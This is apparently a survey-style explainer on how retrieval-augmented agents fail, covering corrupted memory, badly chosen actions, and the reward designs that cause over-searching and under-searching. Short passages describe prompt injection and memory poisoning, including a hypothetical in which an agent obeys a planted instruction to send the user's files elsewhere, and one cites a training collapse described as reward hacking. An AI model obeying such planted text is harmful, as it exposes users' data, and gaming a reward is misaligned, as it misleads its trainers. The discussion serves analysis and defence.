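# How autonomous retrieval agents fail through bad control policies and corrupted memory

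## How a retrieval agent works and where it can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents fetched for that question as well as from what it learned in training. Training ends at some date and covers some subjects thinly, so a model relying on training alone gives outdated answers and sometimes invents facts. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into three parts. Retrieval queries an outside source, such as a document collection or the web. Augmentation selects and condenses the results relevant to the question. Generation combines those results with the model's own knowledge to write the answer. Ordinary RAG runs each part once, in that order, and searches on the user's question.

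A single search works well when one passage contains the answer, but less well for a question like "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" That question comes from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), which chains simple questions into about 25,000 harder ones, so that a later step needs the answer to an earlier one. Sam Nujoma was the first president, and Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. Searching for the full question might return a list of presidents that answers it. If it doesn't, the agent needs Nujoma's name from the first search to write a useful second query.

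A retrieval agent is a language model that runs retrieval in a loop and chooses its own next action. The literature calls this agentic RAG. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, excludes from the term "active RAG", in which the model writes its answer in a single pass and a drop in its confidence triggers a lookup. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that search for knowledge from agents that retrieve past experience to act better. This distinction blurs once a retrieval agent starts to keep its own records.

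### One question through the loop

An agent's working memory consists of everything it holds during one task, including the request, retrieved text, tool outputs, and its own notes and summaries. Let $M_t$ be the contents of memory at step $t$. A control policy, set by the model's weights and prompt, chooses an action based on those contents, and $\pi(a \mid M_t)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$. The agent samples an action, something outside the model (such as a search engine) returns an observation, and the agent adds the observation to memory, which gives $M_{t+1}$. This cycle repeats until the policy chooses "stop", and the model then writes its answer from the contents of memory. The agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations.

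*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early retrieval agent that many later frameworks resemble. The agent could search for a Wikipedia page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. The model could also write "thoughts", which have no effect on the outside world and return no observation. Each thought is added to the text the policy uses to choose what to do next, so part of the policy's input is text it wrote itself.

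The Namibia question goes through the loop like this:

| Memory | Contents | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | The question | Search "first President of Namibia" |
| $M_1$ | $M_0$, plus a passage giving Sam Nujoma as president from 1990 to 2005 | Write a note |
| $M_2$ | $M_1$, plus the note "First president: Nujoma. Still needed: his successor" | Search "who succeeded Sam Nujoma as president" |
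| $M_3$ | $M_2$, plus a passage stating that Hifikepunye Pohamba took office in March 2005 | Stop and answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba" |

The second search depends entirely on the name Nujoma, which the user never typed. The agent can use the name only because it is stored in memory.

Real trajectories are much longer than this one, which makes the relevant line harder to find. *Knowing What is Missing* (2025) criticizes ReAct-style agents for having to choose each action by attending to an ever-growing mix of reasoning, old queries and generated text. It proposes a controller that explicitly records what the agent has established and what it still lacks. The note in $M_2$ is a small version of that record.

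### The formal model

Mishra and colleagues write the loop as a finite-horizon partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a plain Markov decision process an agent sees the state of the world and picks an action, and the world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the state and gets only observations that carry some information about it. "Finite-horizon" means that the process must end within a set number of steps. The model has seven parts:

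$$\langle S_{env}, \mathcal{A}, \Omega, \mathcal{O}, \pi_\theta, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$$

- $S_{env}$ is the hidden state: the true facts that the question needs, as they lie in the document collection. Here these are that Nujoma came first and Pohamba followed.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions: retrieving, reasoning, using a tool, stopping.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $\mathcal{O}$ links each observation to the hidden state and the action that produced it.
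- $\pi_\theta$ is the control policy, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is working memory.
- $\mathcal{T}$ describes how the hidden state changes. Searching a fixed collection changes nothing, so this part matters mainly when the agent has tools that alter the world.

The textbook way to act well without seeing the state of the world is to keep a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it after each observation. A retrieval agent can't do this because its hidden state lies in an entire document collection, perhaps the whole web, and nobody can list all the possible states. Instead, the agent keeps the text of what it has seen and written, and acts on that. Mishra and colleagues call this working memory a "tractable approximation" of the belief state.

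When two sources conflict, the rules of probability shift a belief state's weight towards the more reliable one. Replacing the belief state with text in memory loses these weights. The policy then has to resolve the conflict while choosing what to do next, and nothing in the text marks a passage as true or false.

The survey defines the state somewhat inconsistently, first as the hidden truth in the documents and a few lines later as the evolving task context, including the agent's own reasoning traces. The first definition is more useful because a memory can be false only if there is a truth separate from it. *GRASP* (2026) models agentic RAG as an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is the information available to the agent: the question, the history, the evidence so far, the tools already used and the number of turns left. This is convenient for training and lets the policy take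 account of the remaining budget, but the model includes no hidden truth that the agent's memory could contradict.

Mishra and colleagues then state what a good policy should maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y, y^*)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[C(a_0) + C(a_1) + \dots + C(a_{T-1})\big]$$

$R$ measures how close the answer $y$ is to an ideal answer $y^*$. $C(a_t)$ measures the time, tokens and API quota that the action at step $t$ uses, and the agent stops at step $T$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the trajectories that the policy produces, and $\lambda$ is the weight the designer gives to this resource use.

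Suppose, for illustration, that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each step subtracts $\lambda$, which is set at 0.05. The trajectory in the table takes three steps before stopping, so it scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. An agent that works this way and is right 95% of the time averages 0.80. An agent that stops at once and answers from training loses no points for steps, so it averages more if it is right more than 80% of the time. If $\lambda$ is raised to 0.2, it only needs to be right more than 35% of the time. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects both over-search (searching when it is unnecessary) and under-search (failing to search when the answer needs it).

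This formula uses an *outcome reward*, which comes only at the end and scores the final answer, ignoring the steps that led to it. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful search that finds the same answer, but the guess ranks higher under this objective because it uses fewer resources.

### Bad choices and false memories

Mishra and colleagues warn that a system with every part of this loop in place can "still fail due to an unaligned policy or corrupted memory". The Namibia question illustrates the difference between these two failures.

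If the memory is again $M_1$, which holds the true passage about Nujoma, and the policy picks "stop", the model answers "Sam Nujoma". Everything in memory was correct and the next useful step was clear, but the policy stopped instead of taking it. A control policy is misaligned when its choices depart from the user's task in this way, either because it was poorly trained or because it pursues another objective.

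Now suppose that the first search returns a web page that wrongly names Hage Geingob as Namibia's first president. The mistake is easy to make because Geingob was the country's first prime minister and, much later, its third president. The agent notes the name and searches for who succeeded Geingob as president. The search engine correctly returns Nangolo Mbumba, who took over in February 2024, and the agent stops and gives his name as the answer. Given what its memory held, the agent ran the right second search and stopped at the right time. This is an example of corrupted memory, which is working or persistent memory that the agent acts on even though some of its content is false, missing or planted.

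In principle, a simple test can show whether memory or the policy caused a failure. The tester replaces the contents of memory with true and complete ones, keeps the policy fixed, and runs the agent from that point. If the answer is then correct, memory was at fault; otherwise, the policy was.

Published failure counts rarely apply that test, though several divide failures in a similar way. Yao and colleagues ran their agent with PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and labelled 50 of its wrong answers by hand. Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same steps, accounted for 47% of the failures. Searches that returned nothing or no useful information accounted for 23%. Nearly all the rest were correct answers whose wording did not match the reference. None of these failures involved invented facts, which made up 56% of the failures when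 the same model reasoned without searching. Searching therefore largely removed invented facts and left the agent's choices as the biggest problem. The sample is small and the model is old. The 23% is also ambiguous, because an empty search leaves information missing from memory, but a badly chosen query may have caused it.

*Aegis* (2025) comes closer to directly counting bad choices made from sound memory. It counts "exploitation failures", in which an agent has gathered the information it needs but fails to use it correctly. With GPT-4.1, these made up 88% of failures on retail tasks, 75% on airline tasks, 60% on file-system tasks and 33% on customer-relationship tasks. The tasks included work such as changing flight bookings, so the shares may not apply to research questions, but they do suggest that giving an agent the right facts solves only part of the problem.

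*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives a more detailed list of failures. Its "Insufficient Context" and "Wrong Context" are memory failures in the sense used here, while premature termination, missed termination and repeated steps are policy failures. The paper puts the two context failures under "reasoning", which is defensible because a trajectory often does not show whether the reasoning or its input went wrong first.

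### How each failure causes the other

A bad choice can corrupt memory in a single step. Suppose the agent searches for "first leader of Namibia" instead of "first President". The results may well list Geingob first, and his name then enters memory solely because the policy chose a bad query. The model can also misread a correct passage and write "First president: Geingob" in its note. The formal model stores the agent's conclusions in the same memory as retrieved passages, so the later steps run exactly as they did with the bad web page. Mishra and colleagues describe a worse version, in which an invented claim shapes the next query and the retriever returns passages that seem to confirm it.

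Memory also influences the policy. Suppose that memory contains a stray line, "successor already confirmed". A policy that would otherwise have searched now stops. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) makes the general point that memory affects behaviour through what the agent recalls, without changing the model's parameters. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in retrieved or supplied content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The policy receives facts and commands as one body of text, so a planted sentence can redirect it.

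Memory can lead to worse choices even when every line in it is true. *Aegis* traces many of its exploitation failures to distraction. Models that applied a rule correctly in isolation did so less reliably when other information surrounded it. This makes the test above less clear-cut, since the same policy might have succeeded with a shorter memory containing the same facts.

### What the formal model leaves out

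In the formal model, memory only grows. After a search, the new memory is the old one plus the observation, $M_{t+1} = M_t \cup o_t$. Real agents run out of room, so they have to summarise and delete. Mishra and colleagues themselves list summarisation and pruning among the ways to update memory, and they describe append-only context as characteristic of the simpler active RAG. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* also counts consolidating and forgetting as memory operations, alongside writing.

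The gap matters because deletion can also cause errors. Compaction means replacing a long working memory with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. A passage that calls Geingob "the first prime minister, under President Nujoma" might shrink to "Geingob, first leader", which is misleading even though no source was false. The add-only rule cannot represent this error. It also cannot represent *provenance*, a record of where a memory entry came from, when, and by what route. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, treats provenance as part of basic memory hygiene and recommends keeping scratch notes separate from durable knowledge.

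The formal model also begins each task with a memory that contains only the question. Many agents have persistent memory too, made up of records they store after one session and retrieve in later ones. *Jev-Mem* (2026) distinguishes this memory from the document collection behind ordinary RAG because its contents come from the agent's own history and need to be maintained and reorganised over time. If an agent wrongly records on Monday that Geingob was the first president of Namibia, it may start from that error when answering a different user's question on Friday.

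Persistent memory splits the policy in two as well. *MemRL* (2026) writes the agent's behaviour as a sum over the memories $m$ that it might retrieve:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathcal{M}_t) = \sum_m \mu(m \mid s_t, \mathcal{M}_t)\; p_{LLM}(a_t \mid s_t, m)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current situation, $\mu$ is the rule that selects a memory, and $p_{LLM}$ is the language model's choice of action given that memory. In most systems $\mu$ is a fixed measure of text similarity, so it retrieves records that resemble the present question whether or not they helped last time. The false Geingob record resembles every question about Namibian presidents, so the agent will keep retrieving it. Attackers exploit this through memory poisoning, the deliberate planting of false facts or instructions in persistent memory.

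The objective also lacks a term for harm. It rewards a good answer and penalizes only time, tokens and API use. For example, the page about Nujoma could carry a planted instruction to send the user's files to an outside address, and the agent could obey it between its two searches before answering "Hifikepunye Pohamba". By the earlier arithmetic, with $\lambda$ at 0.05, the clean trajectory scores 0.85 and the one that leaked the files scores 0.80. The leak lowers the score by the same amount as one redundant search. A designer could add a penalty for harm if someone could measure the harm. Nowaczyk argues for controls outside the model, with the surrounding software checking the model's proposed actions against narrow permissions for each tool and applying fixed budgets and rules for when to stop.

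## Searching too much, searching too little, and knowing when to stop

Over-search and under-search both depend on how an agent decides whether to search again or answer, so a change that reduces one often increases the other. Over-search wastes time and money, and each extra passage could mislead the model. Most of the detailed experiments use open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, since researchers need a model's weights to retrain it and can observe commercial agents only from the outside.

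### How an outcome reward teaches over-search

Many search agents learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Rewarding only the outcome is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ in the general objective to zero. An extra search then carries no penalty and sometimes turns up a missing fact, so training increases the number of searches.

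In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent this way and tracked when it searched. By training step 50, it searched in almost every attempt. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence kept rising and approached half. Searching on a question the model could have answered unaided is a separate kind of waste from continuing to search once it has enough evidence.

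Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered 29.1% of questions correctly without searching, averaged over seven question sets. After training with an outcome reward, it answered 50.2% correctly, with 2.94 searches per question. But it also searched on every question it could have answered correctly without searching. Training reinforced searching because it helped on average, and the reward did not distinguish the questions where it didn't help.

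### Why a flat penalty fails

The obvious repair is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each search. Suppose a guess from training is right 30% of the time on some question, and two searches raise this to 60%. If a correct answer scores 1 and each search subtracts $c$, guessing averages 0.30 and searching averages $0.60 - 2c$. When $c$ is above 0.15, guessing scores higher on average, so training steers the agent away from searches that would have doubled its accuracy.

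The break-even penalty is the gain in accuracy divided by the number of searches needed, so it differs between questions. If one search raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, the break-even is 0.02. If four searches raise accuracy from 10% to 50%, the break-even is 0.10. A flat penalty of 0.12 would remove the nearly useless search on the easy question and keep the two useful searches in the earlier example, but it would also stop the agent from researching the hard question, where searching helps most.

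The break-even penalty also changes during training. An agent that still writes poor queries might gain only six percentage points from two searches, which puts its break-even at 0.03 per search. A penalty of 0.05 then teaches it to stop searching before it has learned to search well, so it gets no practice.

Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty and got lower accuracy than with the outcome reward alone. The number of searches dropped sharply, and training collapsed around step 250. They call the collapse "reward hacking", although by the arithmetic above the agent was maximising exactly the reward its designers wrote. Other fixed penalties may not end in collapse. A small enough penalty would preserve most useful searches, but also much of the waste. They also found that the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300,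 so a rule written in advance about which questions need a search goes out of date.

### A penalty that depends on the question

SAAS, the training method that Tang and colleagues propose, first estimates whether the current model needs to search on a given question. The model makes eight attempts at it, four with search switched off and four with search available. Let $n_d$ be the number of correct answers with search disabled and $n_e$ the number with search enabled. The method then puts the question into one of three classes:

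- **NoSearch**, if $n_d \geq 2$. The model can answer from training.
- **NeedSearch**, if $n_d = 0$ and $n_e > 0$. Only the attempts with search succeeded.
- **Undetermined**, in all other cases.

The reward for attempt $i$ combines the quality of the answer with a search term:

$$R_i = \text{F1}_i + \mathbb{I}[\text{F1}_i = 1]\; R_i^{\text{search}}$$

F1 measures the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the search term applies only to correct attempts. With $N_i$ as the number of searches in the attempt, the search term is:

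$$R_i^{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -0.05\, N_i & \text{NoSearch} \\ -0.05\, \max(0,\, N_i - N_{\min}) & \text{NeedSearch} \\ 0 & \text{Undetermined} \end{cases}$$

$N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any correct search-enabled attempt at the same question. Suppose the question about Namibia's second president falls into NeedSearch, and three of the four search-enabled attempts answer it correctly. Two of them use two searches and the third uses four, so $N_{\min}$ is 2. The attempts with two searches score 1, and the one with four scores 0.9. The remaining attempt stops after one search, answers "Sam Nujoma" and scores 0.

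Restricting the penalty to correct answers makes guessing less attractive. In the earlier example, searching twice and succeeding 60% of the time now earns an average score of $0.60 \times (1 - 2c)$, which falls below the 0.30 for guessing only when $c$ exceeds 0.25. SAAS sets $c$ at 0.05 and allows at most five searches, so a correct answer never scores less than 0.75.

However, four attempts give a noisy estimate. If the attempts are independent, a question that the model guesses correctly 30% of the time is labelled NoSearch in about 35% of cases, Undetermined in about 41%, and nearly always NeedSearch otherwise. $N_{\min}$ is similarly weak because one lucky attempt with a single search sets the standard for all the others. The method is also fairly sensitive to the cut-off for NoSearch. On the 3-billion-parameter model, requiring two correct unaided answers gave 45.8% accuracy, while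 requiring one, three or four gave between 43.0% and 43.7%.

Training runs in two stages. In Stage I the agent gets only the F1 reward, so it can learn to search without pressure to economise. When its performance on held-out questions stops improving, Stage II adds the search term. On the 3B model, the average number of searches then dropped from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady. When Tang and colleagues applied the search term from the start, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. When they fixed the question classes before training instead of updating them, accuracy fell to 42.8%. Both results are consistent with a break-even point that moves during training.

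Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with Search-R1, an earlier agent that learns mainly from outcome rewards, and with *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which rewards good individual steps. The figures below are averages over the same seven question sets, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Training method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 50.2% | 2.94 |
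| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

SAAS is more accurate than Search-R1 and searches less at both 3B and 7B. It also beats HiPRAG on both measures at 3B, but at 7B HiPRAG is more accurate (49.8% against 48.7%) and searches more than twice as often. HiPRAG makes 1.22 more searches per question at 7B for 1.1 percentage points more accuracy, so the extra searches are worthwhile only if avoiding a search is worth less than about 0.9% of the value of a correct answer.

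The top row is the fairest comparison, because Tang and colleagues trained that agent themselves in the same framework. SAAS made half as many searches as that agent at 3B and a third as many at 7B, and its accuracy was 0.7 and 1.5 points lower. The paper describes this as reducing over-search "without compromising accuracy", which slightly overstates the result, since some of the removed searches had evidently been useful. At 7B the losses fell mainly on questions that need several steps: 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue. On the three sets of single-fact questions, accuracy changed by 0.6 points or less.

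### Judging each step

SAAS penalises searches but has no separate test for under-search. HiPRAG checks each step for both over-search and under-search. Its agent marks the steps in its output so that a program can separate them during training. Every step contains reasoning and a conclusion, and a search step also has a query and the retrieved passages between them.

To detect over-search, the program gives the same model only the query, without any passages. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, then compares this answer with the conclusion that the agent reached after searching. If they mean the same thing, the program flags the search as unnecessary. To detect under-search, GPT-5 mini checks each step without a search to see whether the facts are right and whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning. The program flags any step that fails, assuming that the agent should have searched.

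Neither test is exact. A search that confirms a correct belief counts as over-search, even though the agent could not have known beforehand that it was right. Under-search includes steps that fail because of bad logic, which a search might not have fixed.

The reward is:

$$R = 0.8\,A + 0.2\,F + 0.4\, A F\, \frac{N_{\text{corr}}}{N}$$

$A$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, $F$ is 1 if the agent kept to the format, and $N_{\text{corr}}/N$ is the share of steps with neither error. A wrong answer in the right format scores 0.2. A correct, well-formatted answer scores 1.0 if every step was flawed, 1.3 if three of four steps were sound, and 1.4 if all were. Good steps therefore raise the score only when the final answer is correct.

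Compared with the same training without the bonus, HiPRAG lowered the 7B model's over-search rate from 5.2% to 2.3% of search steps. The under-search rate also fell, from 43.3% to 32.6% of steps without a search, but remained high. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.2%. The abstract gives a larger fall in over-searching, from over 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from earlier systems.

Wu and colleagues also trained a 3B model to avoid only one error at a time:

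| Errors that lower the bonus | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Discouraging only over-search made under-search more common and left accuracy slightly below the starting point. Most of the available accuracy gain came from discouraging only under-search, which slightly increased over-search. For these agents, skipping a necessary search hurt accuracy far more than running an unnecessary one.

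The accuracy figures in *HiPRAG* and *SAAS* aren't comparable. *HiPRAG* counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, whereas *SAAS* has GPT-4 judge whether the two are equivalent. The over-search rates aren't comparable either. *SAAS* puts HiPRAG's 7B over-search rate at 19.5%, using a step-level measure modelled on HiPRAG's, while *HiPRAG* reports 2.3%.

### Stopping as a single choice

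Another approach leaves the agent as it is and adds a separate judge that decides when to stop it. After each search $t$, the judge gives the current state a score $s_t$. The agent stops the first time the score reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$\tau(\theta) = \min\{t : s_t \geq \theta\}$$

If the score never reaches the threshold, the agent continues as it would have without a judge. Stopping too early ends the search permanently, whereas missing a good moment to stop adds only one search, after which the judge can try again. Suppose a judge wrongly stops the agent at 5% of the states where evidence is still missing. If the errors are independent, the chance of a premature stop over four such states is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

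Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, shows how a judge deciding when an agent stops searching can score better in evaluation and still make the agent less accurate. Training the judge to label states only as sufficient or insufficient raised its average precision, which measures how well its scores rank good stopping points above bad ones, from 0.732 to 0.828. But the agent's accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5% because the judge stopped it after an average of 1.43 searches instead of 2.64. Luo then trained a judge that also had to list the missing information. Wrong decisions to stop fell from 99 to 24, and accuracy recovered to 35.5%.

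Before building the final judge, Luo measured how many searches the agent could have skipped. The agent was the 7B version of Search-R1, which could make up to four searches per question on HotpotQA. At each point in its trajectories, a probe tried to answer from the question and the passages collected so far, without affecting the agent. On 200 questions the agent made 523 searches, and 143 of them (27%) came when the probe could already give the correct answer. The extra searching was merely wasteful on 60 questions but harmful on ten, where the probe had the correct answer at some point and the agent still finished with a wrong one.

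Stopping each question at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%. Alternatively, a perfect stopping rule could have removed 131 of the 523 searches without losing any of the agent's correct answers. Both figures depend on the answer key, which no working agent has. A correct answer from the probe also doesn't show that the passages supported it, because the probe may have guessed; it answered 18.5% of the questions correctly with no passages.

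Luo's final judge, a 2B model trained on 900 other questions, achieved only a small part of this. On 800 new questions, it cut searches from 2,081 to 2,004 (3.7%), while accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped the agent early on 69 questions, and on 27 of them the probe could not yet give the correct answer. Luo had chosen the threshold because 91% of the judge's decisions to stop were correct in validation, but there were only 11 such decisions. On the new questions, 62% of its decisions to stop were correct.

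Overall accuracy barely changed because early stops were rare and many of the unsafe ones were on questions the agent would have got wrong anyway. Stopping early changed six answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The 27 unsafe stops out of 69 matter more than the small average loss to anyone who relies on the judge to detect when there is enough evidence. The search count also excludes the computation needed to run the judge.

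### Checking that the evidence covers the question

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) gives the judge a more specific task. The method lists the claims that the evidence must support, one for each step of the question. A 3B model compares every retrieved sentence with every claim and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The agent stops only when every claim has a match. On the Namibia question, a passage about Nujoma would cover the first president but not his successor, so the agent would keep searching. But the method doesn't check whether the evidence is true, so a page that falsely calls Geingob the first president could match a claim that doesn't name anyone.

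Roh and Han tested HALT on agents that break a question into follow-up questions, limited to eight rounds of searching. They took "gold" claims from the answer annotations in the test sets. These show what perfect claims would achieve, but such annotations don't exist in real use. They also had a 3B model generate claims from the question alone.

With a 3B agent, gold claims cut search rounds by 37% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 45% on HotpotQA and 20% on MuSiQue. Generated claims cut them by 17%, 18% and 2%. Accuracy changed little. With gold claims on HotpotQA, it fell by 0.9 points, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. These savings are much larger than Luo's, but this agent was far more wasteful to begin with, hitting its search limit on 78% to 88% of questions. Search-R1, by contrast, had already learned during training when to stop.

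The 7B agent had the opposite fault of stopping too early. It stopped by itself on nearly every question, and HALT could trim only 6% to 9% of its rounds even with gold claims. On HotpotQA, 51% of its trajectories ended before the evidence covered every claim, compared with 64% and 79% on the other two sets. To check whether evidence was missing or the checking model had just overlooked it, Roh and Han forced the agent to continue on those questions. Accuracy on the 511 HotpotQA questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Running the agent to its full limit gave slightly less, 31.1%. The gain was 26.2 points where the extra searches completed the coverage and 2.7 points where they didn't, which suggests that missing evidence was the problem.

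Extending only the flagged trajectories raised accuracy across all HotpotQA questions by 8.2 points with gold claims and 7.1 with generated ones. Accuracy on the other two sets rose by between 2.7 and 4.3 points. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, correcting under-search raised accuracy more than correcting over-search did.

These tests used a small pool of passages that always included the necessary evidence. When the 3B agent searched all of Wikipedia instead, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.6% to 10.9%. HALT found full coverage on only 6.4% of questions, down from 67.6%, and saved 4% of the rounds. It was still selective, since accuracy was 39.1% on the questions where it stopped the agent. HALT increased the total tokens processed, but with generated claims it reduced the average time per question from 47 to 41 seconds, because checking sentences is faster than generating more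 searches.

### What larger agents do

Roh and Han tested no model larger than 7B parameters, and their two agents erred in opposite directions, so their results don't predict what a frontier model will do. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including several leading commercial ones from early 2026. Each of its 1,011 multiple-choice questions starts from one research paper, and the agent has to follow citations to one or two other papers that contain the answer. It must choose an option within 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and a budget of 30 points. Reading one section uses 5 points.

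| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.1% | 92,000 | Balanced |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 82.5% | 70,000 | Answers early |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 111,000 | Checks before answering |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 59.6% | 129,000 | Keeps reading |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 54.7% | 180,000 | Keeps reading |

On 47% of the one-paper questions, GPT-5.3 codex answered immediately after finding the necessary paper, and on 67% of the two-paper questions it answered immediately after finding both. It and GPT-5.4 also answered too early, which accounted for 34% to 44% of their failures on two-paper questions. By contrast, Gemini-3 Flash, two DeepSeek models, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 kept reading after finding the right paper on 61% to 89% of one-paper questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 almost always wrote a private note before they answered.

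The two versions of Gemini-3 show that neither a model's size nor its maker alone determines how efficiently it searches. Flash used almost twice as many tokens as Pro but found both papers on only 50% of the two-paper questions, against 75% for Pro. It also ran out of tokens before answering on 28% of all questions. Park and colleagues count those as wrong, so part of its low score reflects the limits they set. Reading on isn't always a mistake either, since the agent isn't told which paper the question-writer had in mind and may be checking what it found.

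*SAGE* (2026) found a similar pattern in slightly older models that searched the web for scientific papers. On questions with short answers, Gemini-2.5-Flash made nearly twice as many searches as GPT-5 and scored well below it. Comparisons between different models can't show that the extra searches caused the lower scores, since a weaker model may search more because its searches keep failing.

Where an agent searches can matter more than how often. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that give several clues to an obscure answer. Both models sometimes started from a weak guess. When the guess failed, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often ran more searches on the same guess, which the paper calls "premature branch commitment". An agent that does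 this searches too much for one candidate and too little for the others, and a penalty on the total number of searches discourages both kinds of search equally. The observation comes from reading cases in which GPT-5.5 did better, so it doesn't show how often each model behaves this way.

Some questions have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Access to search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the average rate at which they correctly declined to answer the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one 3B model, Hermes3. The rate for the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

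Xie and colleagues also varied the number of searches that o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, could make. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at around seven, while its performance on unanswerable ones got steadily worse up to the maximum of 19. A coverage test like HALT's never stops the agent on an unanswerable question, such as who won a match that hasn't been played, because no passage can truthfully support an answer. The agent continues until its own policy or its search limit ends the attempt.

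## Answering from unread or off-target evidence

An agent can stop searching at a sensible point and still lack evidence for its answer. Most search tools return short extracts, called snippets, and the agent must take a separate action to open a document. If it never opens one, it answers from the snippets or guesses. An agent can also carefully read the wrong documents because its queries have drifted from the user's question.

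### Searching without reading

In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, a separate study from their work on HALT, Roh and Han (2026) gave agents three actions. "Search" returned an identifier and a snippet for each of five passages, with the snippet containing the sentences most relevant to the query. "Read" opened one passage in full, and "final" submitted an answer. The instructions told the agent to read at least one passage before answering, unless a snippet contained the exact answer. Each agent had at most ten turns.

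The study used 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and ran every question under four conditions, for a total of 12,000 trajectories. The conditions were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini at medium effort, and GPT-5 mini at minimal effort with a rule that forced it to read. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. GPT-5 mini also judged the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 450 of them again and disagreed with GPT-5 mini on only 17.

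At minimal effort, GPT-5 mini answered without reading anything on 21.8% of HotpotQA questions, 26.4% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 65.5% of MuSiQue questions. In a group of 215 HotpotQA questions where it skipped reading, it got 58.1% right, but it got only 22.5% right on 617 such MuSiQue questions.

Roh and Han then checked where 980 of the wrong unread answers came from by looking for the name or number in each answer in the passages that the search had returned. In 23.7% of cases it appeared in the first 300 characters of a passage, so the agent may have copied it from a snippet. In 58.5% it didn't appear there at all, and they conclude that most of these answers were unsupported guesses. That conclusion depends heavily on the 300-character limit. When they searched the full passages, the share with a match rose to 60.3%. The real snippets were also selected sentences, not the opening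 characters of a passage, so the split between copying and guessing remains uncertain.

### Failing to read and failing after reading

A wrong answer from an agent that read nothing calls for a different repair from a wrong answer by an agent that had the right passage open. Roh and Han separate the two with a pair of labels:

- A **discipline failure** is a wrong answer after too little inspection of the evidence. The label applies if the agent read nothing, if its answer appeared only in snippets, or if the passages it read mentioned fewer than 80% of the names in the question.
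- A **post-gold-read failure** is a wrong answer after the agent read at least one "gold" passage, meaning one that the dataset marks as supporting the correct answer. One gold passage may not be enough for a question with several steps, so the label doesn't prove that the agent reasoned badly.

Wrong answers that fit neither label include those where the search never returned a gold passage. Reading nothing was the most common discipline failure overall, at 56.8%, but GPT-4o mini rarely did this. Its discipline failures mostly came from reading too little.

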